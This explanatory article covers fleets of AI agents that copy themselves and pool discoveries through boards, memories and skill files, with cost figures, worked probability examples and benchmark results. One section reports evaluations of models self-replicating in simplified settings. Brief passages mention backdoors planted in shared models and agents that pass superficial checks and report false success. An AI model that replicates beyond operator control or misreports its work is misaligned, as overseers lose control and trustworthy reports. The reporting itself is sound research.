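# Fleets of AI agents that share what they learn: how copying and pooled knowledge change what agents can do

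## Agent instances, copies and fleets

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions. It searches a database, edits a file or runs some code, then uses the result to choose its next action, sometimes continuing for hours or days. Because the agent is software, its operator can start a second copy as easily as the first, and then a hundred more, without the recruiting and training that a company would need to add a hundred skilled employees.

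Each running copy of a model is an *instance*, with its own tools and its own record of what it has done so far. Many instances running at the same time, usually from one model, make up a *fleet*. In *pooling*, the operator gives the instances some way to read what the others have found, such as a message board or a shared folder, so that a discovery by one becomes available to all. For example, an instance that works out why a program crashes can post the cause so the others don't have to look for it.

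Fleets in 2026 ranged from a handful of agents on one developer's machine to thousands. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, and that in July some 1,200 of the company's agents organised themselves through a shared message board. How large fleets can get is an easier question than how much pooling adds beyond what the same number of copies would have achieved separately.

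### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, in chunks called *tokens* that are mostly a little shorter than a word. The model's *weights* are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training has set. They determine what the model can do, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Its *context* is everything it can read at a given step, which includes the instructions, its earlier actions and the results of those actions. The context has a maximum length. The model has no other memory of the job, so an instance must look up any fact that is in neither the weights nor the context before it can use it.

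A model on its own only writes text. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, defines an agent as a loop that combines a model with tools, memory and feedback from its environment, and calls the software scaffold around that loop a *harness*. In each turn, the harness assembles the context and sends it to the model, which writes a request, such as to run a test. The harness carries out the request with a *tool*, such as a terminal or a web browser, adds the result to the context, and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model reports that it has finished or when the budget runs out.

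Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial system that keeps these parts strictly separate. A log outside the harness records every event of the session, so if a harness crashes, a new one can fetch the log and continue from the last event. Running more agents then just means starting more harnesses. The log also helps when a long task overflows the context window. A common remedy is *compaction*, in which the model writes a summary and the harness drops the original text. Nobody can know in advance which dropped details a later step will need, so the system keeps the complete log where the agent can look them up. Other instances could also read such a log, because it is outside any one instance's context.

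### Why copies diverge

Two instances with the same weights and instructions start out identical but seldom stay that way. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so one instance may open the error log first while the other opens the source code. Their contexts then differ, and every later step builds on that difference. After an hour, one may have the answer while the other is still pursuing a wrong theory. Their weights are still the same, so the other could probably continue from the successful instance's notes if it had them in its context.

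Operators also give instances different contexts on purpose. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude, Anthropic's model, to translate 535,496 lines of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. One instance wrote each piece of code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught faults in code that had already compiled, including a block of memory that the program would have released twice.

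Clement Pang, who builds software for running many agents, similarly said at an event described in *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) that reviewers that never saw the original discussion regularly spot an option the first agent had not considered. These are practitioners' impressions, with no control group, and Sumner works at Anthropic. They fit the mechanism, since a change of context alone can make the same weights behave like a different worker. It is unclear how much real diversity this provides, because every reviewer shares the first agent's weights.

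### How operators make copies

The simplest copy is a fresh instance, which the operator creates by starting a new harness with the same model and an opening prompt. It has no record of what earlier instances did, which is a drawback if those instances learned something useful and an advantage if they went wrong.

A *fork* starts from a copy of another instance's transcript. In Anthropic's software for building agents, the new session gets the whole history up to that point, the original stays unchanged, and the two then continue independently. Suppose an agent has spent an hour reading a large program and the operator wants to try two different repairs. Two forks can each attempt one without repeating the reading, but both inherit any mistake the original made in that hour. Forking copies only the conversation, not the files, so if both sessions edit the same folder, each will encounter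 the other's changes.

The third way is to hand notes to a successor. Pang's long-running agents "retire" before their contexts overflow. A new agent starts, the two exchange information, and the old one shuts down. For moving work between machines, Anthropic advises developers that passing the important results into a new session's prompt is often more robust than transferring the transcript. Superset's *Switching Between AI Coding Agents Without Losing Context* adds that any agent can read text notes, though they lose some detail, whereas a fork keeps everything but works only inside one company's harness.

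Whoever writes the notes has to guess what the reader will need, which is also the difficulty with compaction. Pooling knowledge through text has the same problem, because a post on a shared board differs from a note for a successor mainly in how many instances read it.

### What copies cost and what limits their number

Developers pay a large sum to train a model before anyone can use it. A new instance requires no further training, but running it, which is called *inference*, takes up chips and memory for as long as the instance works. Instances on the same hardware can share one set of weights, but each needs its own memory for its context, and longer contexts need more. A fleet whose instances have long contexts can run short of memory while it still has computing power to spare.

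Sumner reports that the fleet had about 64 instances at its peak, ran for 11 days, and cost around $165,000 in total at list prices. It took in 5.9 billion tokens of fresh input, wrote 690 million tokens, and reread 72 billion from a *cache*, a store of context that the model has already processed. The model was a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, for which Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5 Price* gives $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the fresh input cost $59,000 and the output $34,500. That leaves about $71,500 for the rereading, which was the largest expense and about twice the cost of the output. If all 64 instances ran throughout, each cost about $10 an hour.

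That is cheap compared with the alternative, which Sumner estimates at three engineers for a year, but such costs add up when agents work continuously. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, who told Axios that his team spends far more on computing than on employees. It also reports monthly bills above $150,000 for some heavy users.

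Suppliers also limit how much customers can use. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a maximum for Claude Fable 5.2 of 4 million fresh input tokens and 800,000 output tokens a minute for each customer organisation on the highest standard tier, not counting tokens from the cache. Sumner's fleet averaged about 372,000 fresh input tokens and 44,000 output tokens a minute. The token limits would therefore allow ten such fleets at once, but a second fleet would exceed the tier's spending cap of $200,000 a month. Bigger customers negotiate their own terms. OpenAI ran the fleets of a thousand and more mentioned above, and developing its own models probably helped.

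Shared tools can also limit a fleet. Two minutes into the full translation of Bun, instances sharing one copy of the code began to use commands that hid or erased each other's unfinished work. A separate copy for each instance would have filled the disk, so Sumner settled on four copies, each shared by 16 instances. Even then, one slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes. PHP Boy Scout's *One runner and a fleet of agents* (2026) describes a smaller version of the same problem. For a week in July, a fleet worked on 21 findings at once, but every automated test had to run in one of three slots on one home server, so once those were full, another instance would only lengthen the queue.

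### Copies that agents make of themselves

In all of these cases a person decided to run the fleet. An agent may also start copies under a general permission. For example, an agent in Anthropic's coding software can use *subagents*, helpers that work within its own session. The operator still pays for them and can stop them. *Self-replication*, by contrast, means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself elsewhere without relying on an operator. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for this ability, requires that the copy run and that the replication persist across different computing environments.

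Evaluations have found that AI models have many of the skills needed to self-replicate, but have completed the whole process only in simplified settings. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on the 86 tasks of *RepliBench*. It found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many components and were improving quickly. AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but cautions that the improvement holds only in controlled, simplified environments. The most recent test, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), found that small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them in sequence. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed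 the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the past rate. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer's objection that the experiments showed no self-replication, and notes that the model in charge of the copying ran on a separate server. A review of two earlier studies, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), concluded that neither had shown sustained replication without human help against realistic obstacles.

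Self-replication greatly affects who controls a fleet. It has less effect on what agents gain from pooling knowledge, because a finding is just as useful to an instance launched by another agent as to one launched by a person.

### Four measures of what a fleet can do

*Operational capacity* is what a fleet can get done. It needs four separate measures because a fleet can improve on one without improving on another.

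The *amount of work* is the number of tasks of a given difficulty that the fleet finishes in a given period. Lines of code would be a misleading measure. At its peak, Sumner's fleet wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but Sumner says none of the code worked at that stage.

*Speed* is the time from the start of one task to its completion. If a hundred instances each spend an hour on a separate repair, the fleet does a hundred times the work of one instance, but each repair still takes an hour. To gain speed, the operator has to split one task among several instances, which is not possible for some tasks.

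*Breadth of search* is the number of different possibilities that the fleet examines, so a hundred instances that all examine the same possibility have no more breadth than one. Anthropic recommends teams of agents for debugging with competing hypotheses, where each agent tests a different explanation of the bug.

The *hardest task solved* is the most difficult problem that the fleet completes at all. One way to grade difficulty is by the length of the task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cybersecurity tasks within the models' reach had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a trend that two later models substantially exceeded. Those gains came from better models, but a fleet can also solve harder tasks by making more attempts with the same model. If each attempt succeeds with probability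 *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, a fleet that makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of solving the task.

That calculation depends on the attempts being independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model, and on someone being able to tell the one success from the 99 failures. If no instance can solve the whole problem alone, *p* is zero and more independent attempts don't help. Pooling might help in that case, if one instance can solve a part and another can build on it.

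### One agent, an isolated fleet and a pooled fleet

Finding out what pooling contributes requires comparing three cases on the same budget, for example enough to run one instance for a hundred days.

An operator could spend it all on *one agent given more time*. The agent then works for a hundred days, passing notes from each context to the next. Each step can build on whatever earlier work the notes preserve, but the agent explores only one path at a time, and a bad early decision can affect everything after it.

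The operator could instead use an *isolated fleet*, in which a hundred instances run for one day without seeing each other's work. At the end, the operator collects the results and keeps the best. The fleet tries many approaches, but several instances may well make the same discovery or mistake without knowing that others have made it too.

A *pooled fleet* is the same hundred instances running for the same day, with a shared board added. Reading and writing posts uses tokens and space in each instance's context, which must come out of the same budget.

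Comparing a single agent with a fleet whose agents don't share what they learn shows the effect of working in parallel, and comparing that isolated fleet with a pooled one shows the effect of pooling. An experimenter who compares only a single agent with a pooled fleet will attribute to pooling any gains the extra copies would have achieved without it.

The Bun project shows how easily the effect of pooled knowledge can be confused with the effect of running many instances. Before the translation began, Claude wrote a guide to converting the code and a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. The 64 instances that followed worked from both, and after 11 days their translation passed Bun's entire test suite. Sumner compares the fleet with a team of human engineers, but nobody ran 64 instances without the guide and the table, so it is unknown how much of the speed came from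 those documents and how much from the number of instances. If each instance had followed its own conventions, though, the fleet would probably have struggled to produce a program that compiled.

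## Why sharing discoveries could multiply what a fleet can do

The Bun project did not show how much its shared documents contributed, but a general argument suggests that this kind of sharing should contribute a great deal. People have to teach each other what they learn, whereas an operator can copy software exactly, so whatever one instance learns could in principle reach all the others almost at once.

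### The argument and its advocates

The best-known advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) describes thousands of identical digital agents that each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so each agent gains some of what the others learned. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In a 2025 lecture abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he calls digital networks "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information.

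Part of the reasoning is that copies of a model could plausibly share far more information through weights than through text. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits when they average their weights. A message-board post of 200 tokens holds a few thousand bits. This comparison exaggerates the advantage, since most of the trillion bits may add nothing new.

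However, Hinton is describing how developers train a model. The instances in a fleet run on fixed weights and normally share findings as text, which carries much less information than identical networks can share during training. We therefore can't infer from his point how much running agents can pool.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, host Dwarkesh Patel, known for interviewing AI researchers, imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do almost anything a person can. The company could pay once for a very expensive education and spread the cost over thousands of copies. It could also copy whole teams that work well together. The copies would report what they learned to a central model, which would absorb it and send out new copies. Patel expects "perfect knowledge transfer" inside the company and points to historical data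 suggesting that larger populations produce more ideas. The essay is speculative, and Patel is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such companies will work.

Patel returned to the subject in a Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay on AI timelines. People become good at a job mostly by doing it, but a model loses what it learned in a session when the session ends. Once models can learn on the job, Patel argues, copies could take different jobs across the economy and combine their lessons, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. That AI might become superintelligent even if its algorithms improved no further. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that this ability would probably arrive gradually and that rivals would soon copy each advance, so the first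 company to make progress would not get far ahead.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training already has enough chips to run a huge fleet. AI researchers call this surplus a *compute overhang*. Suppose the company trained its model on 24,000 chips, each of which can generate 2,000 tokens a second, and an instance needs 40 tokens a second. The same chips could then run 1.2 million instances, though the memory each instance needs for its context could lower that number considerably. The world already has eight billion people, so another million workers of similar ability wouldn't obviously transform it. Pooling what they learn is supposed to let the copies achieve more than the same number of people, because copies with the same weights can all take the same update and should find each other's notes easy to understand.

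Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also expect large gains from many agents, but they rely on the agents being different, whereas Hinton and Patel rely on the copies being alike. Evans and colleagues argue that intelligence has always grown out of interaction between different perspectives. They picture an agent that starts copies of itself, gives each a subtask and recombines the results, and they want such groups to have specialised roles and organised disagreement. A pooled fleet needs some similarity, so that agents can easily pass on what they learn, and some difference, so that they have something worth passing on.

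### Five premises and the evidence for each

Put together, these versions of the argument rest on five premises:

1. Copies are cheap, so an operator can run a great many.
2. A discovery by one instance is useful to the others.
3. The instances search different places.
4. The others can trust a finding and put it to use.
5. The work divides into parts that many instances can do at the same time.

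If all five premises hold, a fleet makes discoveries at the combined rate of its instances, and each instance can build on every discovery. The premises need different kinds of evidence, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI alone has the hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, agents wrote about 500,000 tokens on research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way. As a rough check, the Bun translation produced about 900,000 tokens for each working day of engineers' time that Sumner thought it replaced, which is well within that range.

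Their estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems. If an expert-level model needs ten times as many tokens for the same task, the workforce shrinks to a tenth of the estimated size. But Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. That figure holds performance fixed, so we can't use it to predict what the next, better model will cost.

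To learn whether a discovery helps other instances, an experimenter has to give it to some, withhold it from the rest and compare the results. The answer surely depends on the discovery. A command that repairs a broken installation, for example, helps every instance with the same fault and no others. Patel thinks people underrate how much most jobs depend on company-specific skills. That dependence would limit what a copy at one firm could teach a copy at another.

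Skills may also be hard to put into words. Patel compares today's agents to a line of saxophone students who each play once and then write notes for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues that no set of notes would let the last student play well on the first try, and that the experience eventually has to go into the model itself. The saxophone is an extreme case, though, because playing it is a physical skill. Much of what a coding agent discovers is already text, which is why Patel's 2025 essay makes an exception for software engineering.

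The best way to test whether copies search different places is to give many instances the same problem, keep them apart and count the distinct ideas they produce. If they show strong *convergence*, all pursuing the same few ideas, a large fleet will search little more widely than a small one. Patel notes that there are fewer than five prominent AI models and that they resemble each other because they learned from roughly the same data. Switching some of the fleet to another company's model may therefore help less than hoped.

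Trust in a shared finding depends on a *verifier*, a test that reliably shows whether the finding is correct. Proof checkers do this for mathematics, and test suites do it less completely for software. Chan and colleagues point out that mathematics and coding provide fast feedback, while progress in biology might have to rely on slower, noisier or costlier real-world results. The relevant evidence is how often false findings pass the available checks. An attacker might also supply a false finding on purpose. Patel asks how a company that combines lessons from all its users could stop one of them from planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw for later use, in the shared model.

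Finally, some work can't be divided among agents. The *serial depth* of a task is the number of steps that have to wait for earlier steps. Translating a thousand unrelated files has very little serial depth. Developing a new AI model has more, because agents can't study the finished model until training ends, and Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or longer. Timing fleets of different sizes on the same task would show how much of it is serial.

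### A task that needs five discoveries

An invented example shows how much pooling could add if all five premises held. Suppose a task requires five discoveries, and an agent can't start on one until the previous one has been made. Breaking into a computer network can work this way, because each machine the attacker enters reveals the way to the next. If an agent makes discoveries at a rate of 0.01 per hour, each one takes it 100 hours on average, and all five take 500.

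If 100 agents work in isolation, each has about a 0.7% chance of making five discoveries within 117 hours, so the chance that at least one of them does is about half. The median time for the first agent to finish is therefore about 117 hours, which is a little over four times as fast as a single agent working alone.

In a pooled fleet, all 100 agents look for the same next discovery, and whichever finds it tells the rest immediately. Together they make 100 × 0.01 = 1 discovery an hour, so the fleet finishes all five in 5 hours on average. That is 100 times as fast as one agent and about 23 times as fast as the isolated fleet. Pooling is faster because a different agent can get lucky at each step, whereas an isolated agent has to get lucky five times in a row.

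Pooling helps in this example only because the task requires five discoveries in sequence. If it required just one, both fleets would take an hour on average and the board would add nothing. With five discoveries, adding agents also helps the pooled fleet much more. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 cuts its time from 5 hours to half an hour, while the isolated fleet's median falls only from 117 hours to 68.

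The difference is even larger with the fixed budget described earlier, which can run one instance for a hundred days or a hundred instances for one day. One agent would almost certainly finish the task in a hundred days, and a hundred agents that pooled their discoveries would almost certainly finish it in one. If the hundred agents worked in isolation, the chance that any of them would finish within the day would be about 1 in 1,800. Pooling therefore lets the fleet meet a deadline it would otherwise almost certainly miss, though a single agent could eventually complete the same task.

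These figures assume that agents never duplicate each other's work, share instantly, spend no time reading and never post anything false. If agents look at the board only once an hour, the delays add a little under two hours. Duplication can add more. If 100 agents overlap so much that they cover only as much ground as 20 independent ones, each discovery takes 5 hours and the whole task takes 25.

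### Time that more agents can't save

Now suppose every discovery needs two hours of checking before anyone can build on it, and extra agents can't speed up the check, which might be a long computer simulation. Each of the five steps then takes the pooled fleet one hour of searching and two of checking, so the average total rises from 5 hours to 15. Using 1,000 agents cuts the searching to six minutes a step, but the total falls only to 10.5 hours, because the checking takes 10 hours however many agents there are.

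| Average hours to finish (median for isolated fleets) | Without checking | With two hours of checking per step |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 500 | 510 |
| 100 isolated agents | 117 | 127 |
| 100 pooled agents | 5 | 15 |
| 1,000 isolated agents | 68 | 78 |
| 1,000 pooled agents | 0.5 | 10.5 |

This is an instance of *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, which engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If a fraction *s* of one worker's time goes on work that others can't share, and *n* workers divide the rest perfectly, then together they are faster than one worker by a factor of

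S(*n*) = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

As *n* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*s*. In the example, one agent spends 10 of its 510 hours on checking, so *s* is just under 2%. The formula gives a speed-up of 34 for 100 agents and about 49 for 1,000, and the limit is 51. Even this small share of unshared work sets a low limit, and in a pooled fleet of 100 the ten hours of checking already take up two thirds of the time.

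Checking also reduces the advantage of pooling. Without checks, the pooled fleet of 100 was about 23 times as fast as the isolated one, and with checks it was only about 8.5 times as fast. An operator could save time by skipping the checks, but then a false discovery would mislead the whole fleet. If 5% of accepted discoveries are false, the chance that all five are sound is 0.95⁵, or 77%. An isolated fleet makes such mistakes too, but its 100 agents work separately, so one agent's error doesn't ruin the others' results.

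Amdahl's law treats the amount of unshared work as fixed, but operators can sometimes reduce it. Agents could begin the next step while the check is running and discard the work if the discovery proves false. A faster simulation would help more than adding any number of agents. Chan and colleagues mention similar workarounds for long training runs, such as repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though they say it is unclear how far these can go.

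### Discoveries that no copy can make

The calculations so far assume that every agent would eventually make each discovery. But copies of one model may have a *shared blind spot*, a discovery that none of them can make. Suppose each of the five discoveries has an independent 10% chance of being in a blind spot. The chance that the agents can make all five is then 0.9⁵, or 59%. This is the highest possible chance of finishing the task for a fleet of any size, whether or not its agents share what they learn. For a task that needs ten discoveries, the limit is 35%.

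If each agent independently had a 10% chance of overlooking a discovery, the chance that all 100 agents in a fleet would overlook it would be negligible. But if the agents are copies with a shared blind spot, the hundredth will overlook the discovery for the same reason the first did.

A second model could raise the cap. If it also had a 10% chance of a blind spot at each step, and its blind spots were unrelated to the first model's, both would be stuck at a given step only 1% of the time. The cap for five discoveries would then be 0.99⁵, or 95%. Real models learn from overlapping data, so their blind spots are probably related and the gain would be smaller. A person who looks at the problem could help in the same way.

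Pooling can't remove a blind spot, but it would become clear sooner that a large pooled fleet was probably stuck. In the example without checking, the fleet of 100 takes an hour on average to make a discovery it is capable of making. If it has found nothing after five hours, the chance that it has hit a blind spot rises from 10% to about 94%. A single agent would have to search for 500 hours without success for the chance to rise as far. In practice, nobody knows beforehand how long a discovery should take, so an operator would have to guess when to give up.

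### The cost of reading

Reading a post takes compute for each agent that reads it. If every agent reads every post, the number of readings is the number of agents multiplied by the number of posts. For a fleet of 1,200 agents, the size of OpenAI's in July 2026, 70,000 posts would mean 84 million readings.

At 200 tokens a post, each agent would have to read 14 million tokens, 14 times what fits in a million-token context. The whole fleet would read 16.8 billion tokens, which would cost $168,000 at Claude Fable 5's price for fresh input, slightly more than the entire translation of Bun. Larger fleets also tend to write more. If every agent writes the same number of posts, doubling the fleet doubles both the readers and the posts, so the total reading quadruples.

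Reading also takes time away from searching. Suppose each agent posts once an hour and reads every post, at ten seconds per post. In a fleet of 100, each agent spends about 17 minutes of every hour reading, so the fleet searches only as much as 72 agents that never read. A fleet of *n* agents searches as much as *n*(1 − *n*/360) agents that never read. This peaks at 180 agents, which spend half their time reading and do the searching of 90. Beyond that point, each new agent takes more search time from the others than it contributes, and at 360 agents none has time left to search.

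The fleet in the five-discovery example could avoid the problem by posting only the five discoveries, which would make 500 readings in all. But then nobody would report dead ends, and other agents would waste time exploring them again. An operator who wants those reports on the board has to keep most agents from reading most of them.

Agents could search the board and open only what looks relevant. If each of the 1,200 agents opened 50 posts, they would do 60,000 readings instead of 84 million. This works when an agent knows what to look for, but it may miss a discovery that would change its plans if it has no reason to search for it.

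Summaries can help with that. Seventy instances could each read 1,000 of the 70,000 posts and together write a digest as long as 50 posts for the whole fleet to read. That would take about 130,000 readings, some 650 times fewer than if everyone read everything. But each digest would leave out nearly all of what the agents wrote. Patel's 2025 essay describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement that had taken effort to find, because the summary of the session had left out the reason for it. In a pooled fleet, a digest that left out such a reason could lead hundreds of agents to make the same mistake at once, so agents need a way to look up the original posts.

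## Sharing knowledge as text: boards, memories and skill files

The simplest way to share one agent's discovery with another running agent is to put a written version into the second agent's context. On a shared board, like the one OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, each agent chooses what to read. A *memory* is a store of past lessons that the harness searches for the agent. A *playbook* is a list of advice that every agent gets in its prompt, and a *skill file* holds instructions for one kind of task.

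*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. The harness normally shows an agent only the skill's name and a short description, and the agent opens the rest if the skill looks useful. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, skills prepared by experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

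Early text memories served a single agent. In 2023, Reflexion had an agent write comments on its failed attempts and read them before trying again. Voyager, also from 2023, saved working programs as it played Minecraft. Newer systems give an agent lessons from other agents' attempts.

### The life of a debugging procedure

Suppose an agent tries to upload a code change with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of software, but the upload fails because it has no password. The agent could save the change as a file for someone with access to apply later. In *SkillClaw*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turned this workaround into a skill and gave it to other users' agents. They tested it by simulating eight users for six days.

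The system recorded every session in full because an error message partway through often explains a failure that isn't mentioned in the final answer. Each night, another agent grouped the sessions by skill, compared successes with failures, and decided whether to revise a skill, write a new one or change nothing.

Whoever writes a lesson down has to decide how much detail to keep. "Prepare for upload failures" would be too vague to help, while a list of exact commands might work only on the original machine. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared four levels of detail on six sets of coding tasks, testing each set with memories taken only from the others. Without memories, GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of tasks on average within three attempts. Raw transcripts raised this to 53.4% and general insights to 56.0%. In one failure, an agent copied commands from a transcript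 of an unrelated task and ran into errors. The insights mostly helped with working habits, such as testing a change before submitting it. Only 5.5% of their benefit came from passing on a method for solving the problem itself.

Agents don't always write useful skills. When Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills before attempting a task, the agents scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did with no skills. Some never opened what they had written, and some of the advice was wrong but stated with confidence. Automatically optimised skills work better. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a 60.7% pass rate with them on the same benchmark, against 56.4% with the experts' skills and 45.5% with none.

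Full transcripts can also contain private information. *FederatedSkill* (2026) therefore keeps them on each user's machine and sends only proposed edits to a central server, which merges them.

The next step is to check whether the lesson is good enough to share. Ma and colleagues' system tested each new version of a skill overnight on tasks from the previous day, and kept it only if it did better than the old version. The Git workaround passed on the first night. Two revisions passed on the following nights. One made the file names consistent, and the other added a check for passwords left in the code.

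In such a test, a lucky score can look like progress. The score for the group of tasks that included the Git skill stayed at 24% for four days and rose to 32% on the fifth, although no skill had changed the night before. The system had repeated the test and recorded the higher score as the new best. The later of two gains on search tasks, from 30.0% to 34.5%, arose in the same way. In three other cases, scores rose by between 6 and 10 points after a skill had changed. These gains are more convincing, though each also rests on few tasks.

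Other agents have to find the lesson in the shared collection. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, gathered 34,198 public skills and had an agent search them. With keyword search, the agent's top five choices included 27% of the skills that people had prepared for the task. This rose to 63% when the agent searched by meaning, and to 65.5% when the search also included the skills' full text. An agent whose upload has frozen might search for help with a frozen command and not find a skill about missing passwords. One of the rejected revisions to the Git skill would have added an instruction to treat a frozen upload as a failed login.

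An agent may also ignore a useful skill or follow a useless one. Liu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 tasks under increasingly realistic conditions:

| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The right skills, with an instruction to load them | 55.4% |
| The right skills, free to choose | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search of the whole collection | 40.1% |
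| The same search, with the right skills removed | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

The right skills raised the agent's score by 20 points when it was required to load them, but by less than 5 when it had to find them itself. Two weaker models did slightly worse with a search that couldn't return the right skills than with no skills at all. In SkillsBench, agents usually opened the skills they needed, but they had only the few skills supplied with each task to choose from.

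Even a relevant lesson can mislead an agent. Kim and colleagues found that some agents copied a checking routine from memory, passed their own superficial check and overlooked what the task required. An agent with the Git skill might save its change to a file and report success, although the user needed the change on the server. Liu and colleagues got better results when the agent explored the task and adapted the retrieved skills before starting work. Together with searching, this raised Opus 4.6's pass rate on a set of command-line tasks from 57.7% to 65.5%. In Kim and colleagues' tests, however, agents did worse with memories rewritten for the task than with the closest matches unchanged, perhaps because it is hard to tell at the start what a long task will need.

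Finally, lessons go out of date. If the operator gives the agents a new way to log in, advice to save changes as files may waste everyone's time. A simple remedy is to count how often each lesson succeeds and fails, but old successes can hide recent failures. In *Many Steps into One* (2026), agents using such counters gave 7 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers as agents using a rule that tested whether recent results were more likely if the memory had gone stale. At the end, the agents with counters were still using half of the stale memories.

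Correcting the original lesson isn't enough if agents have drawn conclusions from it. One of them might have noted that "these machines can't upload code", and that note would remain after a correction to the Git skill. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured accuracy on questions asked after a correction and found it was 90.7% when the outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% when the researchers removed it. *STALE* (2026) found that a model can recognise that a memory is out of date and still fail to act on the new information. In a fleet, some instances will also have the old version in their contexts already, so they won't see a correction unless they read the lesson again.

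Some services have the agents that use shared lessons help check them. Mozilla.ai's *cq* describes a question-and-answer store where agents confirm entries that work and flag those that are out of date. One sample entry is a warning that the payment service Stripe reports success even when it has refused a request for exceeding a limit. In the hosted version, *cq exchange*, people can accept or reject what their agents propose, and initially only Mozilla.ai's staff could add to the public collection. Anthropic's "dreaming" feature, introduced in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), periodically looks for patterns across many agents' sessions and reorganises their memories. The changes can take effect automatically or after a person reviews them. Human review should catch some bad lessons, but lessons then spread only as fast as people can review them.

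### Learning what to share

When several agents work on the same task, they can share intermediate results as well as finished lessons. Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Share*, studied three teams working on the same question in parallel. Each team had a lead agent that assigned steps such as web searches and calculations to helpers. The shared memory worked as follows:

1. A helper completes a step, and a model summarises the result in 15 to 20 words.
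2. A small model, the *controller*, looks at the question, the summaries already in memory and the new result, and decides whether to save it.
3. All the lead agents can see the summaries of saved results, and can open the full version of any they want.
4. When the teams finish, another model chooses the final answer.

Nobody can label in advance which results will be useful, so the researchers trained the controller by trial and error. They ran each practice question five times and scored each run on its final answer, with extra credit if the first team to finish was right. Training made the controller more likely to repeat decisions from better-than-average runs and less likely to repeat those from worse runs. A saved result earned a bonus if an agent opened it during a run that scored above zero. A small penalty for saving kept the controller from saving everything.

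The comparison tests pooling directly because the baseline was the same three teams working in isolation. On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions, the shared memory raised the accuracy of teams running GPT-5.1 from 47.9% to 49.1% and cut the average time from 1,005 to 781 seconds. The accuracy gain is about two questions and could easily be chance. With a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 30.4% and the time fell by 43%. The time saving is the stronger result because it was large with both models and also appeared on a second benchmark.

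Accuracy depended on what the teams saved. When GPT-5.1 teams put every result into memory, their accuracy on GAIA fell to 44.2%, below that of the isolated teams. When an ordinary language model chose what to save, accuracy was 45.8%, also worse than with no sharing. On the second benchmark, that model saved 44% of results, while the trained controller saved 85% and still did better. Leaving out a small number of harmful results therefore seems to matter more than keeping the memory short. Accuracy on GAIA was 47.7% without the bonus for results that agents opened, and 47.4% without the penalty for saving.

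The advantage over isolated teams remained with two, five and ten teams. But the controller couldn't delete or correct anything it had saved, and the memory lasted for only one question, so this design speeds up a single job but doesn't help the fleet learn from one job to the next.

### Merging lessons from many agents

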